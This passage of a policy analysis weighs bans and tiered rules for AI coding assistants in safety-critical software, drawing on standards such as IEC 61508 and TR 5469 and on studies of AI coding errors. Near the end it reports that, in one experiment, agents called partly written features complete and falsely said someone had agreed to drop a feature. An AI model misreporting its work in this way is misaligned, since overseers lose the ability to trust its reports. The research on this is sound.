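Another argument for a ban is that one model could introduce the same mistake into many products. Suppose fifty manufacturers each need a routine for handling invalid sensor data, and each human programmer has a 2% chance of making a particular mistake. On average, one of the fifty products will contain it. If all fifty manufacturers instead use the same model, and there is a 2% chance that the model consistently makes that mistake, the average is still one product, but there is a 2% chance that all fifty contain the mistake and a 98% chance that none do. The contrast would be less stark in practice because programmers share some misconceptions and a model's answers vary.

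Shared faults matter most in critical systems that run two or more programs, written by separate teams for the same job, so that one mistake can't disable them all. IEC 61508 lists this technique as diverse redundancy. If the teams use the same AI assistant, their programs may contain the same mistake. Using assistants from different vendors might not help much, because their models have probably learned from much of the same public code. ISO/IEC TR 5469 similarly advises developers who use machine learning inside such systems to consider differences in training data as well as in software.

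Regulators already accept that manufacturers share compilers, operating systems and code libraries. When somebody finds a fault in a compiler, the supplier can publish a description of the code that triggers it, and every customer can search for that code. But a model could repeat the same mistake in fifty differently written functions, with nothing obvious to search for. Provenance records would at least show each manufacturer which functions to recheck.

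The argument is theoretical, but it supports a narrow restriction quite well. Where a safety case depends on separately developed programs, a regulator could require that at least one be developed without AI. That would protect the benefit of diversity among the programs while letting the other teams use AI.

### The entry on AI in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the obvious candidate for a precedent. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from about 2018 by the chipmaker Analog Devices, the standard's 2010 edition rates AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and takes no position at SIL 1. The post treats this as guidance on AI in general, and a reader could take it for a rule against using AI coding assistants on the most critical industrial software.

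The entry is narrower than that. Its full name is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and it appears in a table of software architecture techniques, near methods that let a running system retry a failed operation or continue with reduced functions. The accompanying description, which Analog Devices quotes, concerns AI that supports "supervisory actions" in a system's separate channels. All of this is about software that responds to faults while the plant operates, not an assistant that wrote part of a shutdown program months earlier.

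Railway standards have a similar table entry. In a draft amendment of April 2026, the responsible committee clarifies that the table covers the architecture of software that runs in the railway system and doesn't directly apply to support tools or the production of source code. It adds that AI may form part of tools in class T1, T2 or T3. The draft is not yet in force, and publication is planned for April 2027.

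The third edition of IEC 61508 will probably drop the industrial entry, which TR 5469 described as under review in 2024. The foreword to the draft of the software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), limits everything on AI to references to outside guidance and says that deleted techniques are marked "Not Used". A rating for AI in the table would be hard to reconcile with that limit, although the foreword doesn't mention the entry by name. Voting on the software part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

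In BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the draft scope of the general part replaces a single judgment on all AI with the classes from TR 5469. The standard would apply unchanged to Class I, and to Class II only with additional requirements from a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

A separate, binding annex on tools covers how developers plan, classify and document their use of a tool and what evidence they need. As in the automotive standard, one rating is for how likely the process is to detect the tool's errors. IEC's list of the main changes doesn't single out AI tools, so an assistant would presumably go through the same assessment as a compiler.

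The old entry may still be a useful model for writing a restriction. In IEC 61508, "not recommended" is weaker than a prohibition, because a developer may still use the technique after justifying it to the assessor. A regulator could apply the same rating to AI-written code at SIL 3 and SIL 4, so that developers could use it only if they showed why their checks were good enough.

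## The case for tiered rules on AI coding assistants

A "not recommended" rating for AI-written code at SIL 3 and SIL 4 would be a simple tiered rule, because it would not apply to the lower levels. A fuller version would cover everything an assistant does and become stricter with the criticality of the software and with how far the developer relies on the tool's output. Most existing schemes already grade tools by some mix of possible harm and reliance. The argument for adding AI-specific tiers is that those schemes were developed before language models and fit them badly in three places.

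### What the existing schemes miss

The existing rules on tool versions assume that a team owns its tools, which isn't true when a vendor runs the model and can replace it overnight. The draft railway amendment on recording model versions comes closest to fixing this.

A bigger gap is that none of the schemes requires a record of which functions a tool wrote if people verify all of its output. Nobody needed such a record for compilers, because they translate the entire program. But an assistant may have written only 40 of 900 functions. If somebody later finds that one version of its model writes code that mishandles invalid sensor data, the team has to know which 40 to recheck.

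The schemes also deal poorly with cases where one model writes both the code and the tests. In aviation, the assistant needs no qualification as long as people review both, even if the tests repeat the code's mistake.

Switching to another vendor's model for the tests may not help much. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, who found that the models' errors were substantially correlated, and that the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two people working separately.

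### EASA's filter for AI tools

The clearest official statement of a tiered approach is a paper that the EU's aviation safety agency wrote for the heads of Asia-Pacific civil aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). It proposes a "domain-specific, risk-based filter" for AI-based tools. Under this filter, a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. An organisation that relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

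This is nearly the logic of DO-178C, except that DO-178C requires a second person to check much of the work only at Levels A and B. EASA's word "independently", taken literally, would apply at every level. An assistant that wrote Level C code would then need qualification if the only person who checked the code was the programmer who had asked for it. EASA may not have intended this, since the reading rests on one word in a conference paper that isn't binding.

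The filter applies to tools that "approved organisations" use, and these include airlines and maintenance firms as well as companies that design aircraft. The paper doesn't mention coding assistants. For its AI conference the year before, EASA (2025) scheduled a panel on "operational tools" in approved organisations, with speakers from Airbus Protect and Swiss International Airlines, and a talk about a language model that helps with troubleshooting at the Lufthansa Group. EASA was probably thinking of tools like these at least as much as of tools that write flight software.

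### Do EASA's AI drafts cover development tools?

Regulators mostly do not restrict AI assistance in safety-critical software development. EASA is working on two large drafts, but both mainly concern AI that people use while they fly, maintain or control aircraft.

EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. According to a summary on a drone website, 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, the draft focuses on supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI for later. The summary's list of exclusions includes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and AI verification tools that work without independent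 human checks. If that paraphrase is accurate, the draft wouldn't forbid an AI that replaced the human reviewer of flight control code, but it would provide no route to approval.

Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's Concept Paper on AI was published on 3 June 2026 and was open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It extends the earlier guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which people may be remote or absent. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's account of the opening chapters, reports that the proposal covers large language models and that scrutiny rises with the criticality of the application. Off-the-shelf models would face strict limits on how critical their use could be.

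Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows "AI-based tools" as a separate strand of work for 2024 to 2027, alongside the rulemaking and the Concept Paper. The strands may overlap, since Charrier referred engineers to Issue 03 in his talk on AI tooling. Even so, a company that wants to know how EASA will treat a coding assistant has little more to go on than the paragraph from Kuala Lumpur and the existing tool rules.

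In the United States, the FAA's 2017 circular predates AI coding assistants, and the FDA's passage on development tools doesn't mention tools that write device software.

### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

The standards bodies have gone further than the regulators. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged, grades AI on two scales. One consists of the technology classes, from Class I (existing safety standards are enough) to Class III (no known method reduces the risk sufficiently). The other, the usage level, describes the AI's role:

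| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Runs in the safety system, which can use it to make decisions automatically | A neural network that triggers emergency braking |
| A2 | Runs in the safety system, but can't make its decisions automatically | An AI that diagnoses faults in the system |
| B1 | Helps only in development, and the resulting function can make decisions automatically | An assistant that wrote the elevator's ten-degree limit |
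| B2 | Helps only in development, and the resulting function can't make decisions automatically | An assistant that wrote a display for an operator |
| C | Is not part of the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An AI that changes how often the safety system has to act |
| D | Has no effect on the safety function, because the developer has isolated it | An AI confined to a sandbox |

B1 and B2 are loosely worded, and the elevator and display examples follow their most natural reading. An AI that audits code on top of all the required human checks arguably belongs in Level C, which includes techniques that clearly reduce risk further and whose failure isn't critical.

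TR 5469 then combines the two scales. For Class I technology, the developer applies existing standards at any usage level. For Class II, the developer must meet an appropriate set of extra requirements at each level from A1 to C. For Class III, there is no known way to reduce the risk enough at any of those levels. So if a language model belongs in Class III, the report offers no more help to a team that uses it to write braking code than to a team that puts it in the brakes. That seems wrong, because people can read and test the code before the car moves, but nobody can check the model's decisions in advance.

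The scheme also lacks two things a tiered rule needs. Neither scale measures how critical the software is, which the scheme leaves to existing standards such as IEC 61508, and neither distinguishes an assistant whose code five people have checked from one whose code nobody has read. A developer could include these checks in the extra requirements for Class II, where TR 5469 suggests additional verification, but the report doesn't explain how that would work for a coding tool.

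TR 5469 allows only models that finish learning before use from A1 to C. An assistant that kept learning from its users' code would fall outside the scheme. A vendor that replaces one finished model with another every few months stays within it, although this affects the project in much the same way as continued learning.

### ISO/IEC TS 22440

TR 5469's successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, matters more because the draft third edition of IEC 61508 relies on it for Class II technology. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part explicitly includes in its scope AI that developers use to "design, develop and verify" safety-related functions. BSI gives the same scope for a companion part with worked examples. The working group brings together the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety.

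Appendix C of the specification, on classifying and qualifying AI tools, is the part most relevant to coding assistants. Charrier listed the specification as still a draft in June 2026, but toolmakers are preparing for it. Perforce, which sells code analysers, has run a webinar with the safety consultancy Validas on applying the "emerging requirements" to AI development tools. In the webinar, they also used formal methods to check AI-generated repairs.

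Charrier gives the end of 2026 as the planned publication date for another expected document, ED-324/ARP6983. Tan describes it as a development process for machine-learning components, meaning AI that goes into the product, so it is not an aviation counterpart.

### Company rules and sign-off

Companies can act faster than committees, and some already restrict how AI-written code enters a product, as Innolitics does with its sign-off rule. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes an assistant at the car supplier AUMOVIO that has a separate checking function, which developers in a pilot used more than any of its other functions.

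*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) proposes a fuller scheme for regulated industries, with three tiers of oversight:

- **Human in the loop:** for work with the greatest consequences, the coding agent stops and hands control to a person, who must approve the approach before the agent writes any code. A person reviews the evidence again before release and authorises it with a cryptographic signature.
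- **Human over the loop:** the agent writes and tests the code by itself, and a person approves its release.
- **Automated with monitoring:** the agent does everything, and people step in only when monitoring shows a problem.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) grades the AI agents that a company builds for itself, and adds a separate extension for coding assistants because of their security record. Its most useful idea for safety-critical work is having a person approve the approach before coding starts. Someone who has to approve the approach is more likely to ask what the elevator program should do when the airspeed sensor fails. The scheme also has the company record the reviewer's identity, the times of the review, the reasons for the decision and any changes the reviewer made. Its lowest tier would be hard to use in certified aviation software, where even Level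 D requires evidence that the program meets its requirements.

A rule that a senior engineer must sign off AI-assisted changes is simpler and makes someone experienced answerable for the result, but seniority doesn't guarantee attention. An engineer who receives 30 changes a day and spends 15 minutes on each needs seven and a half hours to review them. Tan points out that a recorded approval shows that a person had the authority to accept the work, not that the work is correct. A senior engineer who wrote the prompt also isn't an independent checker.

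### An illustrative tiered rule

Regulators could combine these ideas into one table. The version below is only an illustration, and no regulator has proposed it. It uses five demands:

- **Record:** the team keeps a provenance record of which parts the AI produced, with which model and version, and who checked them.
- **Fixed version:** the team names one version of the model and assesses the effects before moving to another.
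- **Human author:** a named engineer answers for the work and must be able to explain it to an auditor.
- **Different checker:** whoever, or whichever tool, checks the work had no part in producing it.
- **Bar:** the team may not use AI for the task.

| Worst harm from a failure | Documents | Tests | Code | AI check in place of a person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight or none (Level D, class A) | No demand | Record | Record | Record, different checker |
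| Minor injury (Level C, class B) | Record, human author | Record, different checker | Record, human author | Record, fixed version, different checker |
| Serious injury or a few deaths (Level B, class C) | Record, human author, different checker | Record, fixed version, human author, different checker | Record, fixed version, human author, different checker | Bar |
| Many deaths (Level A) | Record, fixed version, human author, different checker | Record, fixed version, human author, different checker | Bar, unless the developer shows that the checks catch the model's errors | Bar |

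These demands would add to the checks and tool qualification that existing standards require. The rows are based on the harm a failure could cause, and the match between aviation levels and medical classes is approximate. SILs and ASILs don't fit the rows neatly because they also depend on how likely the dangerous situation is. "Documents" includes requirements and safety analyses, and "code" includes any model from which a generator produces code. The last column covers language models, not conventional analysis tools. A team that does the full set of human checks could always add an AI audit without having to meet any of these demands.

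The last column of the table departs furthest from current practice. DO-178C would let a tool replace the human reviewer of Level A code with only TQL-5 qualification, but the proposed rules would bar language models from that role at the top two levels because of the risk of common-cause errors.

### Four cases

In one example, an AI agent writes the code, tests and user guide for software that shows the crew the cabin pressure. The safety assessment puts the software at Level D. The team has to record the model and version used for the code and tests, which the agent's own logs could probably supply, but the rules require nothing for the guide. An AI may check the test results in place of a person, as long as it isn't the one that wrote the tests. Otherwise the team works as before. A regulator that demanded much more would be using its inspectors' time on software whose failure means slightly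 more work for the crew.

An infusion pump calculates how fast to deliver a drug, so its software belongs in class C. Suppose a doctor prescribes 5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, the patient weighs 70 kilograms, and each millilitre contains 1.6 milligrams of the drug. The right rate is about 13.1 millilitres an hour. The requirements let nurses enter the weight in pounds, but the assistant's code treats every weight as kilograms. When a nurse enters 154 pounds, the pump delivers 28.9 millilitres an hour, more than twice the prescribed dose.

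If the same assistant writes the tests, it may well make the same assumption, in which case the tests will pass. Unlike IEC 62304, the table would require a different checker, who would work out the expected rate from the requirement and find that the pump's rate is wrong. Of the four cases, a tiered rule would make the most difference in this one. The manufacturer could still separate the pump's history screen from the dose calculation and treat the screen as class A.

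The elevator program, a flight-control law, is Level A. Engineers could use AI to draft its tests and documents if they met all four demands, but by default they could not use it to write the code. A team that wanted an exception would have to show, for instance, that its reviews and tests catch the kinds of faults the model makes.

*Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes one possible approach, in which engineers write the specification, the language model only drafts the code, and separate tools produce formal proofs about the functions. Such a proof would show that the code meets the specification, but not that the specification is right.

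A **substation controller** opens circuit breakers when a power line develops a fault. If it fails to act, a fallen line may stay live and kill someone who touches it, so the third row applies. The maker would need a record, a fixed version, a human author and a different person to check the code, and couldn't replace that checker with an AI.

It is hard to decide who should assign each product to a tier. In aviation, the regulator can examine the safety assessment behind a criticality level. The maker of a substation controller would often grade its own product, with no certification authority to challenge the grade. The tiers are also based on what happens when one unit fails. If a utility installs the same faulty software in 200 substations, the result could be a regional blackout, which is far worse than the single failure used to set the tier. Engineers keep changing a controller's logic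 for years after installation, so a rule that stopped at delivery would miss much of the work.

### Would developers game the boundaries?

Any graded rule gives developers an incentive to land just below a boundary. They already have that incentive because existing standards require more work at higher levels, and requiring a provenance record and a fixed model version adds little to that extra work. Splitting a program so that less of it is critical isn't really gaming the rule if the separation is genuine, because it leaves less code that can hurt anyone.

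A developer can misrepresent reliance on AI more easily than potential harm, for instance by calling code "fully verified" after a quick look. EASA warned the Asia-Pacific authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, though it was discussing AI systems in general. One answer is to require a human author who can explain the code, because an auditor can pick ten functions and ask the author to explain them. This would catch an engineer who had approved everything without reading it, but probably not one who had read the code and misunderstood it.

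How the rule measures AI use also matters. If its requirements applied only once AI had written 30% of a program, a team could stay at 29% by having people write the menus and an assistant write the dose calculation. The table avoids this by setting requirements for each piece of work, whatever its share of the program. A developer could still have an assistant write a function, then retype it and present it as human work, and no wording of the rule would prevent that.

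Tan would probably object more to the table's single scale than to its boundaries. Tan assigns AI's role separately to each unit of engineering work, and denies that the possible arrangements form such a scale. A repeatable automatic check, a measured error rate and an engineer's judgement give different kinds of assurance, so one can't simply rank them.

Tan applied this to the analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside a wing, divided into 17 units. An AI wrote the program that draws the part, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. Established software did the stress calculations. Some of the stresses looked acceptable, but the evidence that the calculation had settled on a stable answer fell short of the standard set beforehand, so those results went to an engineer for judgement and did not count as passes. This was one small demonstration run by Tan, who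 doesn't claim that it shows the whole workflow is dependable.

The objection has some force, because two functions at the same criticality level can differ greatly in how easily anyone can check them, and the table treats them alike. But the table's columns capture part of the difference between tasks, and a rule with a separate decision for every unit would be much harder to audit. The best idea to borrow from Tan is the requirement to decide in advance what happens when the evidence falls short. Applied to the table, this would mean that a team that can't find a different checker for a class C function would have to discard the AI's version and have an engineer write it.

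### Would the rules age too fast?

The slow pace of rulemaking is a harder objection. EASA published its AI roadmap in May 2023 and its first proposed rules two and a half years later. Comments closed in March 2026, and according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not published its responses as of September. EASA has yet to issue a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. The new edition of IEC 62304 isn't due before 2028. Over the same period, vendors have released several generations of coding models.

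Some of these requirements would stay useful longer than others. It will make sense to ask who is responsible for code, who else checked it and which tool produced it, whoever or whatever writes it. Requiring a fixed model version could keep a team on a model that makes more mistakes than its successor, so the illustration lets a team change versions after assessing the effects. A ban on AI-written Level A code could become obsolete quickly or remain right for decades. The exception for developers with good evidence allows for both possibilities, but it works only if the regulator has staff who can judge that evidence.

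A tiered rule could follow the pattern of American aviation law, with a short principle in law and the table in guidance that the regulator reviews every year or two. Aircraft programmes can last longer than that, so a project would need to keep the version that applied when it began, unless it chose a newer one.

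## What errors AI assistants put into safety-critical code

The arguments for a ban, for tiered rules and for no new rules all depend on what mistakes AI makes, how often it makes them, and whether they differ from people's mistakes. The closest evidence comes from cars, spacecraft software and small control devices. Much of it concerns models that vendors have since replaced, and even recent papers may test old ones. For example, *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (Sriram, Pradhan and Saha, 2026) reported security defects in up to 49% of AI-written C programs, but it used CodeLlama 7B and DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, small models from about three years earlier.

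### Coding rules in C and C++

MISRA, named after the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, is a set of rules for writing C and C++ in critical systems. Both languages allow many constructions that compile but misbehave when run. One rule forbids code in which the compiler silently converts a signed number into an unsigned one, because −1 becomes 255 when stored as an unsigned eight-bit number. DO-178C requires developers to set and follow a coding standard, and MISRA is a common choice.

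In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) asked the free versions of five chatbots for fully MISRA-compliant C++ code that calculates checksums, which let a receiver detect corrupted data. A static analyser, which inspects code without running it, found 13 MISRA violations in the code from DeepSeek-V3, 18 from GPT-4o, 25 from Microsoft Copilot, 32 from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 67 from Meta AI. The programs were 52 to 69 lines long, and DeepSeek's didn't compile.

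These counts exaggerate the danger. Twelve of GPT-4o's 18 violations came from a single line of test data, and only one breach of a required rule was in the checksum code itself. GPT-4o corrected that breach when Umer pointed it out. Umer tested one program per chatbot and did not compare the results with human-written code. All five models are now out of date.

*Generation and Verification*, the study of the coding assistant at the car supplier AUMOVIO, includes a human baseline. The researchers took 822 functions from production code, had Qwen3-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon Nova Pro write them again from the same requirements, and counted breaches of rules modelled on MISRA and on AUTOSAR, an architecture standard for car software. The table shows the average number of breaches per function, with the best and worst AI result in each column.

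| Who wrote the code | C, coding rules | C, architecture rules | C++, coding rules | C++, architecture rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| AI, best result | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| AI, worst result | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.88 | 0.24 |

Every model wrote C that broke fewer coding rules than code already in production cars. *Generation and Verification* attributes this mostly to the checker. Engineers often leave out an input check that the calling function has already made, and a checker that examines one function at a time counts the omission as a breach. The models add the check everywhere, which improves their score without necessarily making the code safer. The extra branches take up memory and make it harder to work out how long the program could take to run. The engineers did better on the C++ coding rules, which depend more on AUMOVIO's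 own conventions. The paper doesn't report whether any of the generated functions compiled or met their requirements.

The number of rule violations also depends on which files the checker examines. In *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026), AI-written versions of one car module failed because of MISRA violations, but the reference version also showed violations once the checker included its header files. A MISRA count gives some indication of how tidy the code is, but is weak evidence of whether it will work.

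### Cruise control and spacecraft code

Models seem to find it harder to get code's behaviour right than to follow coding rules. In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model that runs on a desktop computer, to write an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance behind the one in front. The model kept trying until its code passed a set of automatic checks, which took 16.3 attempts on average over three runs. Tests of the code's behaviour accounted for eight of them, about as many as the checks on structure, compilation and coding rules combined.

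In a driving simulator, the finished versions stayed about 10 metres behind a car that moved unpredictably and never braked harder than the specified limit. But this is one function from one small model, and the result depended as much on the checks as on the model, whose first attempt at the cruise control was faulty.

Fonseca, Nunes and Silva (2025), in *Automated AI-Driven Code Repair*, describe a trial at Critical Software, a company that works on space systems. They used GPT-4o-mini to repair faults that a static analyser had reported in existing code. In about 170,000 lines of C for a spacecraft platform, reported issues fell from 33 to 8 and places that needed a security review fell from 49 to 31, but test coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercised, also fell, from 96% to 86.5%. On a second, smaller space project, issues fell from 18 to 5 and test coverage barely changed.

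The drop in coverage may mean that the repairs added code that no existing test reached, though Fonseca and colleagues don't give a cause. Some other models appeared to outperform GPT-4o-mini only because they deleted the offending code. Fonseca and colleagues also warn that a repair may pass the tests and still change what the program does. Their tool was an exploratory prototype from a master's project, and nobody used it in production.

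### Misread requirements

The least worrying errors are those that stop the program from compiling. In *CommBench* (2026), an example from outside the safety field, seven models wrote code for a specialised library that passes data between graphics processors, and none of the programs compiled. Five of the models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, called functions that the library doesn't contain. Avionics and car companies use many in-house libraries that models have rarely seen, so this kind of mistake is probably common there, but the compiler finds it within seconds.

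A misread requirement is more dangerous because the resulting code is well-formed. *RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on software for embedded devices, the small computers inside machines. One task was to translate programs between embedded operating systems, and on average only 17% of the translations from HarmonyOS to RT-Thread passed. In many failures the translation looked reasonable, but the model had misinterpreted a parameter or dropped some behaviour that the original system provided implicitly.

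Another task concerned state machines, which describe a device as a set of states and the events that move it from one to another. Ten of the 12 developers whom Huang and colleagues interviewed called working with state machines a core part of their job, particularly in safety-critical systems. The models were reasonably good at turning a description into a diagram and clearly worse at turning the diagram into working code. So even if a reviewer confirms that an AI's plan is correct before it writes any code, the code may not follow the plan.

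People misread requirements too, and the best comparison with AI repeats an experiment from 1986. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities separately write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to 69 combinations of AI coding agent, model and programming language. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran the 48 programs that passed a screen of 200 test cases on a million random inputs.

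Two or more of the 48 programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they had failed independently. The shared failures occurred across different vendors and programming languages, and many came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Like human programmers, AI agents tend to make mistakes on the same parts of a specification as each other.

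This gives some support to the earlier argument that when a system relies on several separately written programs, one should be kept free of AI. Ron and colleagues simulated groups of three programs that vote on each answer. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs in a million, and a group of three on 131. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged less than one. Voting still helped a good deal, since 68% of the groups never failed. The experiment doesn't show whether a mixed group of human and AI programs would do better, though the restriction assumes it would.

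### Rare conditions

Much of the code in a control program handles rare events, such as a sensor that stops sending data. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on this kind of code with five simulated control tasks. In one, the controller must keep a vessel's pressure within limits, open the vent whenever the door is open, and go to a safe state if either sensor's data is out of date. The agents read a description in plain English, wrote the program and their own tests, and decided when to submit. The researchers then checked the program with hidden tests.

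| Model | Passed, out of 15 runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8 |
| Four other Qwen3.5 models | 0 to 4 |

GPT-5.4 failed once, on the hardest task, in which a tank must filter water, let it settle for at least 400 milliseconds, drain it, and start again if something disturbs the process. No other model passed that task in these runs either. With so few runs, GPT-5.4's true success rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 99%. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may well pass all 15 tasks.

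An agent can easily accept faulty code as correct because its own tests are weak. In the simplest task, a pump must start when the tank level is below 30 and stop when it is above 80. García-Carrasco and colleagues explain that an agent may test both limits but overlook that the pump should stay on or off as it was between them, or that it must stop when the sensor has sent no reading for more than a second. The equivalent mistake in the elevator program would be to test 249 and 251 knots but not a failed airspeed sensor.

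The benchmark probably makes rare conditions look easier to handle than they are, because every hidden test checks something in the written description. A model that follows a thorough description of sensor failures may still not notice when the description leaves one out. Such unnoticed omissions were the main worry about programmers who accept code they didn't write, and none of these results measures them.

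### Memory and timing faults

C and C++ let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for a piece of data, which can crash the program or corrupt an unrelated value. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,223 AI-written C++ programs with 1,695 human-written ones that solved the same programming-competition problems. When run with tools that detect memory errors and other illegal operations, 9.3% of the AI programs that compiled triggered an alarm, compared with 2.6% of the human ones. After adjusting for how many tests each program passed, the odds of an alarm were still about twice as high for AI code.

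Numbers that grew too large for their variable were about eight times as common in AI code as in human code, and writing or reading past the end of dynamically allocated memory was about ten times as common. Reading outside an array in other ways was more common in human code. Mahmud and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, and make no claim about the strongest models. Competition programs are also short, and people write them in a hurry for a judge that checks only the output.

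A stronger model gave nearly the opposite result. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had Claude Opus 4.8 write new versions of ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. They then fuzz tested the programs, feeding them random or malformed input and checking for crashes and hangs. The existing human-written versions had 19 distinct failures and the AI versions had five. The human code included memory errors, such as reading one element past the end of an array. The AI versions crashed only because of faulty libraries that the originals also used.

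One failure, slow performance, occurred only in the AI code. The program `ptx`, which builds an index of the words in a text, used a method whose running time grew with the square of the input. It took more than ten minutes on a 2.6-megabyte file without line breaks and about ten minutes on an ordinary 100-megabyte file, which the human version processed in 15 seconds. Shafique and colleagues had told the model to avoid needlessly slow methods.

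Slow flight control code can be fatal, because the computer has to calculate each elevator command before the next one is due. The code may give the right answer in every test on small inputs and still miss its deadline in flight, so the required analysis of its longest running time matters at least as much for AI-written code as for human code.

Two features of the study favour the AI versions. The researchers used a five-stage process of specification, design, coding and repeated audits, with a person resolving ambiguities, so the result doesn't cover programmers who accept suggestions in an editor. Fuzz testing also detects only crashes and hangs, and a program that does less has fewer ways to crash. The AI version of the file-transfer program `tnftp` avoided one crash because it silently discards letters outside the basic English alphabet typed at its prompt.

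Embedded devices add a type of fault that ordinary programs don't have. *EmbedGym* (2026) lists reasons why firmware, the software built into a device, may compile and still fail on the real hardware. The code may set the wrong bits in a hardware register, treat "on" as "off" at a pin, convert a sensor reading with the wrong formula, or break the timing rules for communicating with another chip. Human programmers make these mistakes too, but a person with the board on the desk usually sees the motor turn the wrong way, whereas an assistant may have only the text of the program.

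### Missing and unrequested functions

The most striking failures in the Linux experiment were features that seemed to exist but did nothing. In `less`, a program for reading text files, the AI version accepted and stored eleven command-line options but never used them. These options remained after four rounds of AI audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. The AI version of `make`, which builds software from source code, passed all the tests that the agents wrote, yet at first it could build little more than a simple C program. Finding and repairing the gaps took roughly another week.

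The agents also declared features complete when they had only partly written them, and claimed that someone had agreed to drop a feature when nobody had. A human programmer may also leave a function half-finished, but usually knows it and can tell a colleague. In the elevator program, a partly written feature would be a maximum-angle setting that the program reads and stores but never applies, so the limit stays at the value already in the code.

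There is less evidence on unrequested functions because none of these studies counted them. AUMOVIO's redundant checks are a mild case, and StarFish Medical's reactivated variable is a worse one. Unrequested code breaks the traceability that certified software needs. For example, an assistant might give an aircraft a fallback for a lost sensor that is aeronautically sound but that nobody specified.

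### Security flaws in laboratory tests and real projects

Most of the large numbers about AI-written code concern security. The most quoted figure comes from Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports Veracode's finding that 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, and that newer and larger models did no better. Shafique and colleagues cite SecureVibeBench, a benchmark in which agents add features to existing programs. The best agent produced code that was both correct and secure only 23.8% of the time. Their own work on Linux utilities involved writing new programs and used a long audit process that the benchmark's prompts lacked, so the two sets of results are not necessarily inconsistent.

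Laboratory tests often use tasks where a flaw is easy to introduce, so their failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. Studies of real projects find lower rates. One analysis, cited in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, examined 7,703 files in public repositories that developers had attributed to AI tools and found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of them. Python, which developers don't normally use for flight controls, had the highest rate of any language studied.

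Neither figure compares AI assistants with human programmers. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that direct security comparisons of human and AI code are rare and mostly small. One of the larger ones, *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026), matched likely AI-written code with human code in real projects. The two had similar structure, the AI code had more comments and less reuse between files, and the security differences depended on the programming language. This comparison also has a selection problem, because it includes only AI code that developers had chosen to keep.

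This evidence supports caution about accepting AI code without review, but it doesn't show that AI code in 2026 is generally less secure than human code, let alone by how much.

### Accidents and recalls

None of these studies follows AI-written code through certification and years of service, so they don't show whether such code has already caused an accident or a recall. Even if no accident or recall had been linked to AI-written code, that would be weak evidence of safety. To make that link, an investigator would need to know that an assistant wrote the faulty function, and existing rules often don't require anyone to record this. Certification also takes years, so much of the code written with recent assistants is probably not in service yet.

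Flying hours can't settle the matter either. A million hours without a software failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about three per million hours, and that bound is some 3,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. One accident traced to an assistant would show that the checks had failed in that case, but not whether human programmers would have made fewer such mistakes.

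### The missing comparison

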